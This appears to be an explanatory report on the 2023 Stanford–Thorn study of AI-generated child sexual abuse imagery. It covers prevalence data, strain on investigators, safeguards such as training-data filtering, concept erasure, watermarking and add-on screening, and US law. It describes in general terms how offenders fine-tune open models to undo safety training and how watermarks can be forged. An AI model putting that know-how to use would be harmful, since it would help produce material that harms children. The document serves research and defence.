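# The 2023 Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn report on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

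## What the report found and how it knew

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows a person under 18 in sexually explicit conduct. Until about 2022, almost all realistic CSAM started as photographs or video. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* that offenders had also begun to make it with openly released AI image generators. The authors expected generated images indistinguishable from photographs to become common in the very near future. They warned that if such images came to make up much of the abuse material online, police and child-protection groups could find it far harder to investigate real abuse.

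The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn published the report on 24 June 2023. The Observatory was a research group at Stanford University that studied the misuse of online services. David Thiel, its chief technologist, wrote the report with Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a nonprofit concerned with the role of technology in child sexual exploitation. They described the problem and proposed countermeasures. In the Observatory's announcement, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, the researchers warned that the problem would probably get worse unless a broad range of parties intervened.

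In *How to Fight Computer-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 2024 podcast by Rozenshtein, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, Thiel said the work began after journalists and policymakers asked the Observatory about AI and explicit imagery. The Stanford researchers looked into it and asked Thorn whether it had seen more activity involving children. Thorn reported a significant rise in abuse material that appeared to come from generative models, compared with almost none in 2022. Five days before the report appeared, Harwell's *AI-generated child sex images spawn new nightmare for the web* (2023) had already described thousands of such images on dark-web forums.

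Stanford scaled back the Observatory in 2024 and several of its leading staff left, but research on the subject continued at the university. For Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a team interviewed 52 people, including police officers, platform staff and victims.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The generators are diffusion models. Developers add noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and train the model to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the trained model starts with pure noise and a written description, then repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts until a picture matching the description remains.

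The result need not resemble any one picture in the training data. A model that has learned two things from separate images can join them in a single new one, an ability called concept combination. This is the root of the trouble. A model trained on many ordinary photographs of children and many explicit photographs of adults has both ingredients, whatever its developers intended. Thiel said that makers of legal adult imagery had run into this by accident, when models depicted children nobody had asked for. (Abuse images were in the training data too, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* later announced.)

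A model's parameters, or weights, are a large file of numbers that holds everything the model has learned. A company can keep this file on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and keep records of them, or publish it as an open-weight model (usually called "open-source" in 2023) that anyone can download, run and alter. The company cannot see how people use copies on private computers, and it cannot recall them. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a legal study from the Observatory, pointed out that developers had released the early diffusion models with few controls against training on explicit content. People kept using those versions after stricter ones appeared.

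The downloaded models were so useful to offenders because they could be fine-tuned, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to change what it produces. According to Thiel, substantial retraining used to cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. During 2023, newer methods developed by researchers spread, and retraining came to require only a few hundred dollars and a home computer. These methods leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on file, which people can share like any other file. A large hobbyist community had formed around the open models, with much of its effort going into legal adult content, and offenders adopted the same techniques.

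*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) later called the arrival of open diffusion models in 2021–2022 a significant step-change, because people with and without technical expertise could misuse them. Portnoff also co-wrote the 2023 report, so the paper only weakly confirms it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that finds CSAM online and seeks its removal, provides better support. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders who generate this material still prefer open models.

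### The figure of under 1%

The report's claim about prevalence rests on one measurement, from an internal Thorn study that sampled online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Less than 1% of the CSAM files that members shared were photorealistic and AI-generated, and that proportion had risen consistently since August 2022.

Thiel told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Thorn used software to measure how photographic the files looked, so nobody had to examine the material itself. By that measure, the generated images were becoming more realistic. Analysis of the chats in these communities was consistent with this trend, since many members, though not all, wanted images as close to photographs as possible.

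This is good evidence that the practice existed and was growing, because Thorn looked at the places where offenders trade, and both files and conversations supported that conclusion. It is a much weaker estimate of the practice's size.

The report's figure of under 1%, and rising, counts only photorealistic images, so it leaves out generated material that looks like a drawing or an obvious fake. It also covers only images shared in the sampled communities, which excludes any that people generate on a home computer and never share. The share on ordinary social media may be quite different. The figure also doesn't include a rate of growth, so the rise could be from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 0.9%.

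Detector errors matter a lot when generated files are this rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 file in 200 is generated and that the software wrongly flags 1 real photograph in 200. A set of 20,000 files would then contain 100 generated ones and produce about 100 false alarms, so about half of the flagged files would be mistakes. The software could also miss generated images, since the best ones are the hardest to tell from photographs.

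The choice of denominator is easier to overlook. Offenders trade the same photographs for years, so most files in such a community are old. AI-generated images can therefore be a small share of all the files but a much larger share of the new ones, which investigators care about most.

### How generated images get in the way of investigations

American companies must report CSAM that they become aware of on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them on to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. The system depends on finding the most pressing reports quickly, and NCMEC marked about 53,000 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

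Much of the sorting relies on hash matching, in which a program reduces each file to a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known images. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies, which held more than 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. The method is cheap and fairly accurate, and it works well for this material because the same images keep circulating. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Of the 29.4 million images companies submitted in 2025, only 48% were unique.

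A match usually means the material is old. NCMEC's staff review unmatched files first because they may show ongoing abuse.

Each generated image is new, so its hash is not on any list, and analysts can mistake it for the first evidence of a new crime. They can add the hash once they have seen the image, but its maker can produce many more in the meantime. If half of the previously unseen images were generated, half of the searches that began with them could be for children who do not exist. Analysts could also dismiss a photograph of a real child as a fake.

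Companies have little reason to separate real CSAM from AI-generated material before they report it. Pfefferkorn explained that a company faces heavy fines for failing to report real CSAM but is generally immune if it reports too much, so she expected companies to report everything and leave the sorting to others. NCMEC's later figures support her prediction. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies had labelled just over 11,000 that way, although NCMEC had added an option for it to the reporting form in October 2023.

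Practitioners say the predicted strain is real. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators now have to decide whether each new image shows a child in danger or was generated by a model. This is testimony about workload, and a count of delayed or missed rescues would be stronger evidence.

Investigating a generated image can still lead to a child who needs help or an offender who has harmed one. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Thiel also observed that people caught with generated images usually have photographic CSAM as well. However, investigators can no longer rank cases solely by whether the images are new.

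Thiel told Rozenshtein and colleagues that communities were fine-tuning models on images of known victims to produce new pictures of them. Hash matching cannot recognise these new pictures, even when the database contains every earlier photograph of the child. The IWF found the same practice in 2023, and it has continued. On one forum that IWF analysts examined in December 2025, members offered 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. Often, IWF experts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never took place.

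It is hard to measure how much new AI-generated images of a known victim add to that person's suffering. The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in which nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images of them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates diffusion models, so it is evidence about circulating images in general. But it suggests that new images can harm a known victim even when no new abuse took place in front of a camera.

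### Did the forecast of growth hold?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published the first substantial count four months after the report. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), its analysts collected every AI-generated image that users of one dark-web forum posted in September 2023. They found 20,254 and assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. Of these, 2,978 broke British law: 2,562 as realistic "pseudo-photographs" and 416 as non-photographic images such as drawings. Twelve analysts spent a total of 87.5 hours on the assessment, or about 28 seconds per image.

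This showed bulk production, on a larger scale than a share of "under 1%" suggests. But the images came from one forum with its own preferences, where a few regular posters had made large batches of them. The IWF added that AI material made up a small part of such forums.

The IWF counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, an increase of more than 260-fold. Its total for images and videos together was 8,029, only 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both figures are right, the number of still images fell. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 items for the two years together, which leaves about 7,000 stills in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, a drop of roughly a third.

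The IWF's analysts think some offenders moved from still images to video when open video models became widely available in 2025. The IWF also says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In 2023, one month on one forum yielded 2,978 criminal images, more than a third of what the IWF counted everywhere in all of 2025, so its totals cannot be an estimate of how much of this material exists. A change in search habits could easily explain the 14%, but the jump in video is too large for that to be the only cause.

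NCMEC's yearly count of reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with generated images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure as follows.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services: possible CSAM in training data | 1.1 million |
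| Other CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI | over 145,000 |
| Other AI-related exploitation, such as in chats | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

Amazon had been scanning the data it planned to use to train its own models. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explained how those scans created the appearance of a surge in AI-generated images. NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick whether they are reporting a generated image, a request that a model refused, or an old photograph in a training set. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with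 the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. The company had also set its matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false.

By then the misreading had spread. The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025) had presented all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM. The correction came in January 2026, when articles including The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) traced most of the year's increase to Amazon. But *Position* (2026), a research paper from July, still cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the first half of 2025 and compares them with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined. NCMEC's own figures for those two years total 71,700.

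A later version of NCMEC's page on generative AI leaves out Amazon's reports and gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000". This is the better figure to use, and it is about six times the 2024 total. Even that comparison is shaky, because Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the same box on those, the 2024 total is inflated too. The later version also raises the number of unclear cases from 133,000 to 200,000, which accounts for most of the gap between the rows of the earlier breakdown and its stated total.

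Pfefferkorn concluded from the Amazon story that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" and that there had never been a massive increase. She was right about the first half of 2025 as the press had reported it, but NCMEC's full-year breakdown, published two months later, makes her conclusion look too strong. About 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed or generated such material, or tried to, including those who used AI on existing abuse files. Only about 7,000 of these were classified as actual generation or possession. The growth is real, but much of what NCMEC can see is attempts and alterations, and a report of an attempt does not mean that an image exists.

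None of these counts updates Thorn's 1% figure, because none measures the share of files traded by offenders that are AI-generated. Dividing NCMEC's 158,000 AI-generated files by the tens of millions that companies send in wouldn't give that share either, because staff label only some of the files (14.6 million in 2025), and a company's report is not equivalent to a post in an offender community. There are only verbal descriptions of the share itself. In December 2023, Portnoff told PBS that Thorn's research showed it was small but growing consistently. In March 2026, the IWF still called AI material a relatively small part of the illegal content it acts on.

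The report's forecast about realism has been its most accurate. When IWF analysts saw their first AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023, they could identify them by misaligned backgrounds and misshapen bodies. By that October, even trained staff could not tell the most convincing images from photographs, and by 2025 the same was true of video.

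## The proposed countermeasures and how they have fared

Once a generated image looks like a photograph, analysts have few ways to tell the two apart, so stopping such images earlier matters. Thiel and colleagues proposed measures at several stages. Developers can keep pictures of children separate from explicit pictures when they assemble training data. They can also retrain a finished model so that it no longer depicts one or the other, and make it mark its output. Online services can run software that recognises new abuse images, and websites that distribute models can refuse dangerous ones.

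*Generative ML and CSAM: Implications and Mitigations* predicts that none of its proposed countermeasures will hold for long against people determined to get around them. Pfefferkorn, who drew on the proposals in 2024, thought they could help limit the material but expected it to keep spreading for some time.

### Separating children from explicit content

Developers can remove CSAM from training data by using hash matching to find known images and classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a type of image, to find unknown ones. They have good reason to do so, since the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known abuse images in one public training set. But removing CSAM alone is not enough because of concept combination, so developers also have to remove either images of children or explicit content.

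Neil Kale, Portnoff and their colleagues demonstrated concept combination with harmless features in *Position*. They trained small image models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of people with glasses who were not blond. The models then produced blond people wearing glasses, which no training picture had shown. The share of generated images that combined the two features rose from about 0.1% with 750 training pictures of people with glasses to about 1.5% with 1,000.

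That threshold is encouraging for filtering, because it suggests that a developer need not find every picture. However, those percentages measure how often the models combined the features without being steered to. When the researchers steered a similar model towards black hair with glasses, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for a success rate of about 9%. The second result is the relevant one here, because offenders steer models deliberately.

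Thorn has advised developers to keep explicit pictures of adults separate from ordinary pictures of children in training data. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, Thorn called one early open model a uniquely high risk, partly because its developers had trained it on both. Models derived from it were still the most popular choice in offender communities.

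Companies have accepted the advice in rather loose terms. Thorn's 2024 *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* sets out a voluntary commitment to detect and remove CSAM and to address "the risk" that comes from having children alongside adult sexual content, but signatories can choose how to do this. Stability AI, which makes image models, lists "eliminating harmful content from our training data" among its safeguards in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how much the filters miss.

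### How well does filtering work?

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues published the first real test of concept filtering in December 2025, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children from training data and measured what the resulting models could still generate. They filtered out children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define and therefore to filter.

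They began with more than 20 ways of finding children automatically. Some estimated ages from faces, some answered questions about a picture, and others searched the captions. The researchers ran them on two sets of web images that people had labelled by hand. These were the best performers:

| Best detector using | Set 1: children found | Set 1: false alarms | Set 2: children found | Set 2: false alarms |
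|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Images only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

(A false alarm is an image without a child that the detector flags anyway.)

The highest-scoring detector found 94% of the images of children, which would still leave 6 million in a dataset that had 100 million. About two thirds of the images it flagged contained no child. The researchers could not afford to use the most accurate detector on their larger training set, so they used one that found 87% of the children.

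The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, with everything else the same. The smaller training set had 2.3 million images, of which an estimated 9,800 still showed children after filtering. The larger had 34.3 million, with about 519,000 images of children left. Since the researchers could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, they tested for images of a child wearing glasses, with glasses standing in for explicit conduct. Human raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses.

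The filtered models still produced it easily. A user would need at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or at most 9 with the larger training set. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so 12 attempts corresponds to a success rate of a little over 20% per attempt. A filter that cut the success rate to 1 in 10,000 would force a user to make about 30,000 attempts for the same 95% chance, and a company running the model on its own servers would have a fair chance of noticing.

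Filtering had some effect. Raters were less confident that the filtered models' images showed a child with glasses, and the children looked about seven years older. But they still appeared to be about 15 on average, below the legal line of 18.

For open-weight models even this protection disappeared. After fine-tuning, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one on the smaller dataset, and no more on the larger. Filtering also made no significant difference to models adapted to depict one particular child, which matters for the victims whose likenesses offenders already reproduce. (Only five raters, all internal to the project, judged those images.)

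Creţu and colleagues tested whether a perfect filter would have done better. They used a cartoon character that did not exist when an open model was trained, so the training data could not have contained it. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried, but after they fine-tuned it on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. A better detector could therefore make a closed model much safer, but it would not secure a model that anyone can retrain.

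Filtering also damaged some harmless images. One filtered model had trouble producing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its training data had children in them. Women generated as "mothers" looked older, and one model tended to depict women in a less photographic style. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. Standard measures of image quality barely changed, so a developer who relied on them could miss the damage. The researchers expect larger datasets to reduce the difficulty with playgrounds and similar subjects, but not the skew in how the models depict people.

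The figure of 12 attempts is specific to children with glasses, the stand-in for CSAM. The figure for CSAM could be quite different, because CSAM is a more complex combination and the stand-in covers only images with faces, mostly of clothed people. Commercial models are also far bigger than those tested, which the researchers think would make filtering less effective. The comparison between filtered and fine-tuned models is more reliable than any single count.

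The larger gap is that the researchers tested only the removal of children from training data. A developer could instead remove adult sexual content and keep the children, which would preserve the model's ability to depict playgrounds and mothers. Nobody has run the equivalent test of that approach, but one precedent is discouraging. The developers of a popular open model left out the images that a classifier scored as most explicit, and later researchers found that it could still generate explicit content. The cartoon experiment also suggests that users could restore adult content by fine-tuning, and hobbyists who make legal pornography with open models have reason to do so.

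### Testing when the test is a crime

Creţu and colleagues had to use glasses because American law, like that of many countries, makes no general exception for research. This affects every countermeasure, since a developer normally finds out whether a safeguard works by attacking it. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what in the United States:

| | View CSAM | Use its hashes | Train software on it | Generate it |
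|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the police are allowed to test a model directly, and they may lack the money or expertise. The developers who know the models best either test harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject. A tester might check whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults, then infer whether it could combine the two. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot show that a safeguard against the combination works.

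Kale and colleagues conclude that standard AI safety methods do not fit this problem, because those methods assume that researchers can inspect the dangerous data, provoke the dangerous output and publish a shared benchmark. For example, methods that make a model resist harmful fine-tuning usually require training on the task they are meant to block. Kale and colleagues support the legal restrictions and want hotlines and the police to give vetted researchers narrow, secure access.

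Stanford's interviewers found independent evidence that legal risk was hindering testing at mainstream AI companies. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives may face criminal liability when users generate the material, depending partly on the model's intended purpose and its moderation policies. A cautious company lawyer could take this as a reason to test more thoroughly or to avoid testing.

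Even specialists work without direct access to CSAM. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, explained in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that when one of Thorn's own models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review the material.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

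Filtering cannot help with a model that has already been trained. For such models, Thiel described concept erasure to Rozenshtein and colleagues, in which the developer resumes training to make the model bad at depicting a chosen thing. A model that can produce explicit content, for example, would lose the concept of a child. Thiel had heard from platforms that erasure appeared to work "to some degree", and suggested that it might become standard practice for commercial sites that distribute models.

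Erasure is attractive because retraining a large model without the unwanted images can be prohibitively expensive. But according to Kale and colleagues, existing methods are vulnerable to adversarial prompts and offer only a probability that the knowledge is gone. For CSAM, Kale and colleagues want a stricter guarantee that abuse images in the training data no longer influence anything the model produces. Only retraining without those images reliably achieves that. Erasure can also unintentionally damage related concepts.

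Fine-tuning is again the main difficulty. If it can teach a model a character that was not in its training data, it can presumably restore a concept that erasure has only suppressed. Kale and colleagues say that users easily reverse such safety training in open models. Erasure therefore makes most sense where a company keeps control of the weights. On a public download site, it would mainly stop people from producing the material by accident or with little effort.

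### Marking generated images

Provenance marking labels an image when a model produces it, using metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the picture. An analyst could use the mark to recognize that an image is AI-generated, and perhaps to identify the model that made it, but marking would not prevent abuse imagery from being made. Pfefferkorn urged Congress to invest in technology for verifying where images come from.

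Many of the models already in circulation add no marks to their images, so an investigator can infer very little from the absence of a mark. An unmarked image could be a photograph or the output of an older model.

False marks are a more serious problem than missing ones in this field, although removal is the main worry for most uses of watermarks. A missing mark leaves investigators no worse off than before. But an offender who photographs real abuse could add a mark to make the picture look generated, hoping that investigators will set it aside, and the child might then not be rescued. Kale and colleagues report that watermarks tend to be easier to steal and put on other images if they better survive fine-tuning and attempts at removal.

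Even a genuine mark showing that AI was used can mislead, because offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse photographs, and the edited image still shows a real victim. There is not yet a reliable way to record which part of a picture a model changed. Until there is, marks are useful for tracing a model that keeps producing abuse imagery, but they are a poor reason to close a case.

### Detecting new images

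Detection is the last of these measures to take effect, when somebody uploads or sends an image. It is the only one that can catch images from models already in circulation, because it doesn't depend on how developers built the models. But it misses images that stay on a home computer or in forums that nobody scans.

Unlike hash matching, classifiers can flag an image nobody has seen before. However, a classifier that detects abuse may not be able to tell whether a model made the image. Thiel said in early 2024 that fewer tools existed for new video than for still images, and this weakness has grown since offenders began using video models.

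It is hard to know how good the classifiers are. Kale and colleagues say that accurate ones require data from offenders, which most organisations cannot hold, and that even organisations with access to such data have no public benchmark for comparing their products.

Thorn has a commercial interest in this countermeasure because it sells Safer, detection software that combines hash matching with classifiers. In a product sheet for AI developers, Thorn (2025) also recommends removing abuse material from training data, separating children from adult content and testing models for dangerous prompts. Its researchers give much the same advice in their papers. Because Thorn both helps to define good practice and sells tools for following it, it has a reason to favour measures that customers can buy.

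Thorn's commercial interest does not make its advice wrong. It is a nonprofit, and its staff have published a good deal that does not help sell its products. For example, Portnoff's paper with Kale lists imperfect detection among the reasons nobody can guarantee a clean dataset. But the commercial interest makes independent testing more valuable, and without a public benchmark, customers have to rely largely on a vendor's own claims.

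### What hosting platforms can do

Model-hosting platforms distribute models that other people have altered. Thiel asked what responsibility these platforms have for add-ons that make abuse imagery easier to produce, and thought the law was unclear. The platforms could refuse to host such add-ons, or apply concept erasure to the models they distribute.

Progress has been slow. According to Thorn, the hosting platform Civitai reported in its first self-assessment under the voluntary commitments that it had no gaps on one item, had made some progress on four and had not started on two. Two more did not apply. Civitai said it had no training data to clean because it does not develop its own models. That is a fair answer, but a rule written for developers can fail to cover the site where people get altered models.

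*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined image tools on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The investigators looked at widely used tools and set up their own to see what people asked for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7% of cases the target was a minor. Only 3% of the tools they audited showed any evidence of safeguards. The requests went to a selected group of tools, so they are weak evidence about the site as a whole, but that selection does not easily explain the near absence of safeguards. In PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* (2023), Hugging Face had said that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to identify and remove abusive material.

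Kale and colleagues reject the objection that child safety needs more consistent use of existing methods rather than new science. But the objection has some force for hosting platforms, because a site can put a basic filter on a popular tool without new research.

Screening uploaded models is harder. Platforms can keep a list of hashes of known abusive models, but a small change to the file defeats an exact match. They cannot test a suspicious model by running it, because a successful test would produce CSAM. The volume is also large, with users of a single site training hundreds of thousands of add-ons in a month.

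In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test an add-on without producing any pictures. They attach the add-on to its base model, feed in random noise without any description, and record the model's internal activity. Averaging this activity over many noise samples gives a numerical profile of how the add-on changes the model. A classifier then compares the profile with those of add-ons whose training data is known.

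The team, which included Portnoff and other Thorn staff, developed the method by training 1,000 add-ons on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They also tested it on add-ons from public sites and on ones made to generate CSAM, which they accessed through organisations legally authorised to hold them. They report that it reliably identified the harmful ones. A simpler method that uses the add-on's numbers directly sometimes scored higher, but the researchers found that it was partly detecting which dataset an add-on came from, a shortcut that would fail on add-ons from a new source.

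This is the most promising of the newer tools because it replaces an illegal test, generating images, with a legal one. But a platform would need a very low rate of false alarms. If it received 200,000 add-ons a month and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, its staff would have about 2,000 harmless files to review and could not settle the doubtful cases by generating images. The method also looks only for add-ons trained directly on abuse material. It does not cover merged models or add-ons that look harmless but become dangerous when combined, and it cannot examine files that offenders share outside public platforms.

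## What the law covers and what policy followed

Technical measures leave a good deal of AI-generated CSAM in circulation, and what the police can do about it depends on the country. In Britain, it is a crime to make, share or possess it. In the United States, its legality depends on how the image was made, because the Constitution protects some images of children who do not exist. Most of Pfefferkorn's February 2024 analysis of US law still holds.

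### When is a generated image a crime in the United States?

The First Amendment protects most speech, including pictures. The Supreme Court has excluded both CSAM and obscenity from that protection, but for different reasons.

CSAM falls outside First Amendment protection because it harms the child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban it even when it is not obscene. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, and circulating them makes the harm worse. Selling them also gives people a financial motive to abuse more children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish people for possessing such images at home.

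Obscenity law is about how offensive and worthless a work is, whether or not its maker hurt anyone, so a drawing of an imaginary child can be obscene without being CSAM. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Some CSAM could fall outside that definition, and Pfefferkorn's example is a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone.

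Pfefferkorn's analysis of CSAM law turns on whether an image has a link to a real child:

| Image | Link to a real child | Can the government ban it as CSAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse | Shows the abuse | Yes, including possession at home |
| Altered image of an identifiable child | Shows the child's likeness | Yes, according to most appeals courts that have ruled |
| Image from a model trained on abuse imagery | The model learned from photographs of abuse | Probably |
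| Wholly virtual image | None | Probably not |

Altered images of identifiable children damage the children's reputations, privacy and emotional health, even if nobody abused the children to make them. Several federal appeals courts have therefore held that the First Amendment does not protect these images. The Eighth Circuit disagreed about images made without a photograph of abuse, but still upheld a distribution charge because of the harm to the child shown. The main federal CSAM statute bans distributing altered images and making them for distribution, but not simply possessing them.

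The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison when the person shown is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act can cover nude images that do not meet the legal definition of sexually explicit conduct. But it does not cover images that someone makes and keeps without publishing, or wholly virtual images, which show no identifiable person.

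Pfefferkorn saw a strong argument for banning images generated by models trained on abuse imagery. Making these images depends on a collection of abuse photographs. The continued circulation of those photographs harms the children in them again, and a trade in training data could give people a reason to produce more of them. The argument is easiest to apply to an offender who has fine-tuned a model on such photographs.

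It is much harder to apply to general models whose training data happened to include some abuse images. If any such image is enough, every sexual picture of a child that these models produce could count as CSAM, including pictures that would otherwise be wholly virtual. A court might well want a closer connection between the abuse images and the generated picture. A prosecutor would also have to prove what was in the training data, and the statute punishes only people who act knowingly.

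### Why wholly virtual images are the hard case

Congress tried to ban wholly virtual child pornography in 1996 by extending the legal definition to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because the ban covered images that were neither obscene nor the product of any child's abuse. The government had defended the ban with several arguments that people still make for banning AI-generated images.

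The government argued that the images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse, and that offenders could use them to seduce children. The Court answered that the state may not suppress speech because it might lead someone to commit a crime, or ban material for adults because a child might see it. The government also argued that virtual and photographic images belonged to one market, so ending the trade in photographs meant ending the trade in both. The Court replied that a ban on photographs deters the abuse needed to make them, but making a virtual image involves no abuse. It suggested that indistinguishable virtual images would drive real ones out of the market, since few producers would risk abusing children if they could use a computer instead.

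That last prediction now looks doubtful. Thiel observed that people caught with generated images usually have photographic CSAM too, which suggests that many offenders collect both. But this evidence covers only people who were caught, and it does not show what they would have collected without AI.

The government's argument about proof has held up better over time. It argued that if virtual images look exactly like photographs, a defendant with real abuse photographs can claim that a computer made them, and the prosecution may be unable to prove otherwise. The Court answered that banning protected speech to reach unprotected speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately that the government might be able to justify a narrow ban if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images. He noted that in 2002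 the government could not name any defendant acquitted on those grounds.

The images have since become as realistic as Congress feared, and investigators already struggle to sort them. This does not necessarily mean that prosecutions fail, because prosecutors often have other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the photograph or an identified victim. A record of acquittals would be the best support for a ban, because it would answer Thomas's objection directly.

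Congress responded to the 2002 decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn found it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two phrases. She also found no court opinion on whether the new wording was constitutional, perhaps because virtual images had rarely been realistic enough to meet that standard.

The same Act created a separate offence for obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. Prosecutors had seldom used it. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn counted 138 court decisions that cited this offence and 7,475 that cited the main CSAM statute. She suggested that obscenity was harder to prove, but that prosecutors might turn to this offence once it became even harder to prove that a real child was involved. Most sexually explicit images of children would probably meet the *Miller* test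 for obscenity, but not all. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent because the drawing was not patently offensive.

### The Anderegg ruling

Federal prosecutors used obscenity law to charge Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. They allege that he used an image generator on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the account to NCMEC in October 2023.

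The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish people merely for having obscene material at home. *Osborne* made an exception for CSAM, but only to protect the children in the pictures. The government conceded that Anderegg's images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one, so the exception did not apply. Because of that concession, the court did not have to decide whether abuse imagery in a model's training data would change the outcome.

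The judges had "some concerns" about where the precedents draw the line, given how far image generators have advanced, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it. A concurring opinion, which the Institute for Justice attributes to two of the three judges, suggested that the Supreme Court revisit the issue. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) describes the concurrence as a request for more guidance in light of the new technology.

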